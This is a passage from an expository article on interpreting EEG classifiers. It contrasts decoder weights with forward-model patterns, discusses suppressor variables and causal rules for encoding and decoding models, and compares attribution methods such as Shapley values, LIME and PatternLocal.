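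|---|---|---|---|
| An experimenter adds 1 to the right-hand input only | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The shared fluctuation d rises by 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The evidence of movement s rises by 1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |

A perturbation map measures the kind of change in the first row. In this network, more alpha on the right raises the score. But it would be wrong to conclude that right-hand movement increases alpha there, or that every brain process that increases alpha there also raises the score. For example, if the participant grows drowsy and alpha rises equally on both sides, the score stays the same.

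A correlation map can mislead in the opposite direction. Even if a network uses only eye movements, its map can match the real changes in alpha over the motor cortex.

### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with two users. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where in the brain a function arises. Someone building a computer interface for a paralysed person needs an accurate estimate of that person's brain state, wherever the information comes from. The weights of a linear classifier suit the second purpose, but a surgeon who relied on them could remove the wrong tissue.

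A forward model describes how signals in the brain produce the recording:

x = As + ε,

where x holds the values at all the channels, s holds the signals and ε is noise. Each column of A is a pattern, which shows how strongly, and with what sign, one signal appears at each channel. A decoder works in the other direction and estimates the signals as ŝ = Wᵀx, where each column of W holds the weights for one signal. Haufe and colleagues proved that the patterns belonging to a given set of weights are

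A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Σ_ŝ that of the decoder's outputs. With one output, Σ_ŝ is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, the covariance of each channel with the output. With several correlated outputs, such as the scores for four classes, the last factor separates their contributions.

In their example, a classifier uses x₁ + 2x₂. Channel 1 has a mean of 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 has a mean of zero in both. Within each condition, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. In simulated data, the correlation with the condition was 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

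To find the pattern, we need the covariance over both conditions together. The difference in means raises the variance of channel 1 to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27 and leaves the other entries unchanged, so

Σₓw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0).

The pattern correctly shows the signal in channel 1 only, whereas a surgeon guided by the weights would look mainly at channel 2. The weights are still the right ones for classification. With both channels, the classifier is correct on about 99% of trials, compared with 93% for channel 1 alone.

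Haufe and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated grid of 64 channels, where the signal made up 10% of the recording and an unrelated disturbance 60%. Every classifier gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained only the disturbance. The correlation between the weights and the signal's true layout ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the patterns. Forcing most weights to zero didn't solve the problem.

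Correlating each channel with the class gave 0.87, because the correlation was weak wherever the disturbance drowned out the signal. The covariance, which doesn't divide by a channel's overall variability, did as well as the patterns. A correlation map can therefore underrate an electrode that picks up the relevant activity along with a lot of noise.

They also analysed five minutes of EEG from a person sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed. They extracted five alpha rhythms and tested how well a single small source of current in the brain could reproduce each scalp map. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights. The largest weights were always near the middle of the head, even for rhythms that came from the visual areas at the back.

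These results cast doubt on whether sharply focused gamma maps locate brain activity more precisely. A perturbation map resembles a map of weights, and weights can differ sharply between neighbouring electrodes because subtracting one signal from the other removes what they share. A small bright spot may therefore show where the network can best separate the signal from noise, rather than a small source directly beneath it. The gamma spots did lie in plausible places, but testing whether they locate activity better than ordinary maps would require recordings with a known source, such as simulated EEG.

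### The limits of the formula

The formula assumes that the decoder is linear, that none of its outputs is a combination of the others, and that the part of the recording its outputs don't explain is uncorrelated with them. Even then, the pattern describes whatever the decoder extracted. If the decoder fails to remove some of the noise, the channels that record that noise will appear in the pattern too. Haufe and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on new data before interpreting a pattern, but a decoder can be highly accurate by relying on eye movements, and its pattern will then include any brain activity that accompanies them.

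A nonlinear network has no fixed weights to put into the formula, because the effect of each input depends on the others. We can still calculate each input's covariance with the network's output, but the proof no longer guarantees that this shows where a signal appears. The covariance can even be zero for every input, as in the earlier example where the class depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Haufe and colleagues suggest fitting a forward model directly, by regressing the recording on the network's outputs. That model can also be nonlinear, but the researcher has to choose its form.

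Band power is also hard to interpret because voltages from different sources add up at an electrode, but their amplitudes don't. Two alpha waves of 2 microvolts and 1 microvolt combine into a wave of between 1 and 3 microvolts, depending on their phases. Haufe and colleagues therefore warn that a linear model of nonlinearly processed EEG can't recover the true sources. A pattern computed from alpha power shows the electrodes where power varies with the output, but researchers can't trace it to a source as they can a pattern of voltages.

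When a linear decoder is fitted by least squares, its pattern only reproduces the ordinary map between channels and class, as the correlation map does. A network can improve on that ordinary map mainly by learning relations that it leaves out, and the linear formula fails for those relations.

### What can each kind of model show about causes?

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal claims each type of model supports. An encoding model predicts brain features from the experimental condition, and a feature is relevant if it is statistically related to the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from the brain features, and a feature is relevant if it improves the best possible prediction when all the other features are already known.

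The conclusions also depend on whether the condition comes before or after the brain activity. It comes before in a stimulus-based experiment, such as one that plays sounds, and after in a response-based experiment, such as one that predicts a movement from the EEG that precedes it.

| Relevant to the encoding model? | Relevant to the decoding model? | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
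|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Provides context | Provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

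An encoding model supports the strongest claim in a stimulus-based experiment because the experimenter can choose the stimulus at random, so no other factor can explain its relation to the brain activity. Responses can't be assigned at random, so if alpha power before a movement is related to the movement, a third factor such as attention may have affected both.

A decoding model alone supports neither claim. Suppose a sound changes activity in the auditory cortex, which changes activity in a frontal area. The frontal activity is an effect of the sound, but it doesn't help a decoder that already has the auditory activity. A rhythm that the sound doesn't affect can help the decoder by accounting for some of the noise in the auditory signal. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides "brain state context".

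They tried both kinds of model on EEG from 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They first separated the recordings into estimated sources to reduce the blur between electrodes. The results suggested that the instruction affected alpha-range rhythms in the motor or visual areas directly (not through any other feature in the analysis), and rhythms in some higher areas only through other brain activity. The rules also assume that no two causal effects exactly cancel and that there is enough data to detect every relation.

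In the Freiburg experiment, the arrow on the screen is the stimulus. The ordinary map of power against class works as an encoding model, so if the arrows came in random order, the arrow caused the fall in alpha. This doesn't establish that the fall in alpha causes the movement. Because the recordings continued during the movement, the fall could result from the movement itself or from the feeling of the fingers tapping.

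A perturbation map is closer to a decoding model, so it doesn't support a causal claim about the brain by itself. It is weaker evidence than the rules require, because it shows what one trained network responds to, and that network may not use the features optimally. A correlation map is neither an encoding nor a decoding model, since it relates brain features to a network's outputs instead of the condition. To claim that the arrow affected alpha, a researcher needs the ordinary map, which relates brain features to the condition and doesn't require a network.

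### Should a suppressor count as important?

A suppressor helps a network only by cancelling noise, so it is the clearest case of a feature that matters to the network but isn't related to the task. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should highlight it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property.

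One example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to interpret the blood pressure reading. If an explanation lists age as important, a doctor may wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another input, and a regulator who saw only the weight could mistake this for discrimination.

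Many popular methods lack this property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested explanation methods on artificial data where the relevant inputs were known, and most of them highlighted suppressors. Wilming and colleagues later proved for a two-input problem that several methods besides gradients and shuffling also highlight suppressors. These include integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one input) and both the independent and conditional versions of Shapley values.

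Shapley values can give credit to a suppressor even when missing features are filled in realistically. In the earlier example with two sensors, the network subtracts the disturbance, measured by the second sensor, from the first sensor's reading. On a trial where the signal is 1 and the disturbance is −1, the readings are 0 and −1 and the output is 1. If the signal and disturbance both average zero and have the same variance, the independent version gives all the credit to the second sensor. The conditional version, which fills in missing features realistically, still gives it half.

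Both versions are reasonable if the aim is to explain the output. From the first reading alone, the best estimate of the signal would be 0, and the second reading is needed to find that it is 1. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes a minimum requirement for calling a feature important, which is that leaving it out makes predictions worse. A suppressor meets this requirement. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues agree that removing a suppressor hurts a model's performance, but they see this as a flaw in tests that check explanations by removing features.

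Weichwald and colleagues defend such features in brain research. They object to calling them confounds, as other researchers had, because the word suggests that these features spoil the interpretation of everything else. They cite a study that used one such feature, gamma activity, to learn about the brain. Gamma activity was unrelated to the experimental condition but helped to decode it, so it had to affect some other brain feature or share a cause with one. The study assumed there were no hidden causes and concluded that gamma activity influenced the rhythm of the sensorimotor cortex.

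Integrated gradients is built on the rule that if two inputs differ in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. That rule requires a non-zero score for a suppressor, while the statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both.

Scoring features by their relation to the output can also credit features that the network ignores. A strict reading of the statistical association property would rule out features that matter only in combination, such as the two signals whose signs have to match. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that relating features to the target one at a time isn't enough, and that a good measure must use knowledge of how the features cause one another.

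Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes a feature's overall relation to the target from the value it adds given other features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the independent Shapley values for debugging a model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for instance to remove the others. Their objection is strongest when someone uses the list to draw conclusions about a disease or a brain. A perturbation map that highlights a suppressor is correct about the network, but calling it a map of movement-related brain activity would be a mistake.

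### Correcting explanations of nonlinear networks

The local covariances that Gjølbye and colleagues calculated for the same-sign example come from their method PatternLocal, which adapts the idea of patterns to nonlinear networks. It explains one input at a time, in two steps. First, an existing method such as LIME approximates the network near that input with a linear model, whose weights are w. PatternLocal then takes real training examples, gives more influence to those that resemble the input, and calculates

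a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where ỹ = wᵀx is the linear model's output and λ is a constant that keeps the result stable when there are few similar examples. The calculation uses ỹ instead of the true class because otherwise it would describe the task and not the network.

They tested the method on artificial 64 by 64 pixel images whose class depended on Tetris-like shapes. In some versions they smoothed the background noise so that neighbouring pixels shared it, which turned background pixels into suppressors. A good explanation had to highlight the shapes and not the background. They compared 11 methods, using networks that were at least 90% accurate.

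PatternLocal did best overall when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But when the shapes moved and the noise was smooth, it did no better than two simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors don't use the network, so a map can match the right answer in this test without explaining anything about the network. In the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show from a second test, which used brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge detectors failed and PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

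Gjølbye and colleagues also chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the correct answers on a separate set of images. This is fair to all the methods, but it can't be done with real EEG because nobody has the correct answers. The scoring also counts any importance given to suppressors as an error, so the results show that PatternLocal avoids suppressors well, not that an explanation should avoid them.

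PatternLocal needs enough similar training examples, and each input feature has to mean roughly the same thing in all of them. Raw EEG voltages don't meet the second condition, because an alpha wave may be at its peak at a given moment in one trial and at its trough in the next. Band power at each electrode is a better choice, though a participant may have few trials that closely resemble any given one. The resulting map could correct the misleading sign on the right side of the head in the alpha example. However, like a correlation map, it could highlight alpha even if the network used only eye movements.
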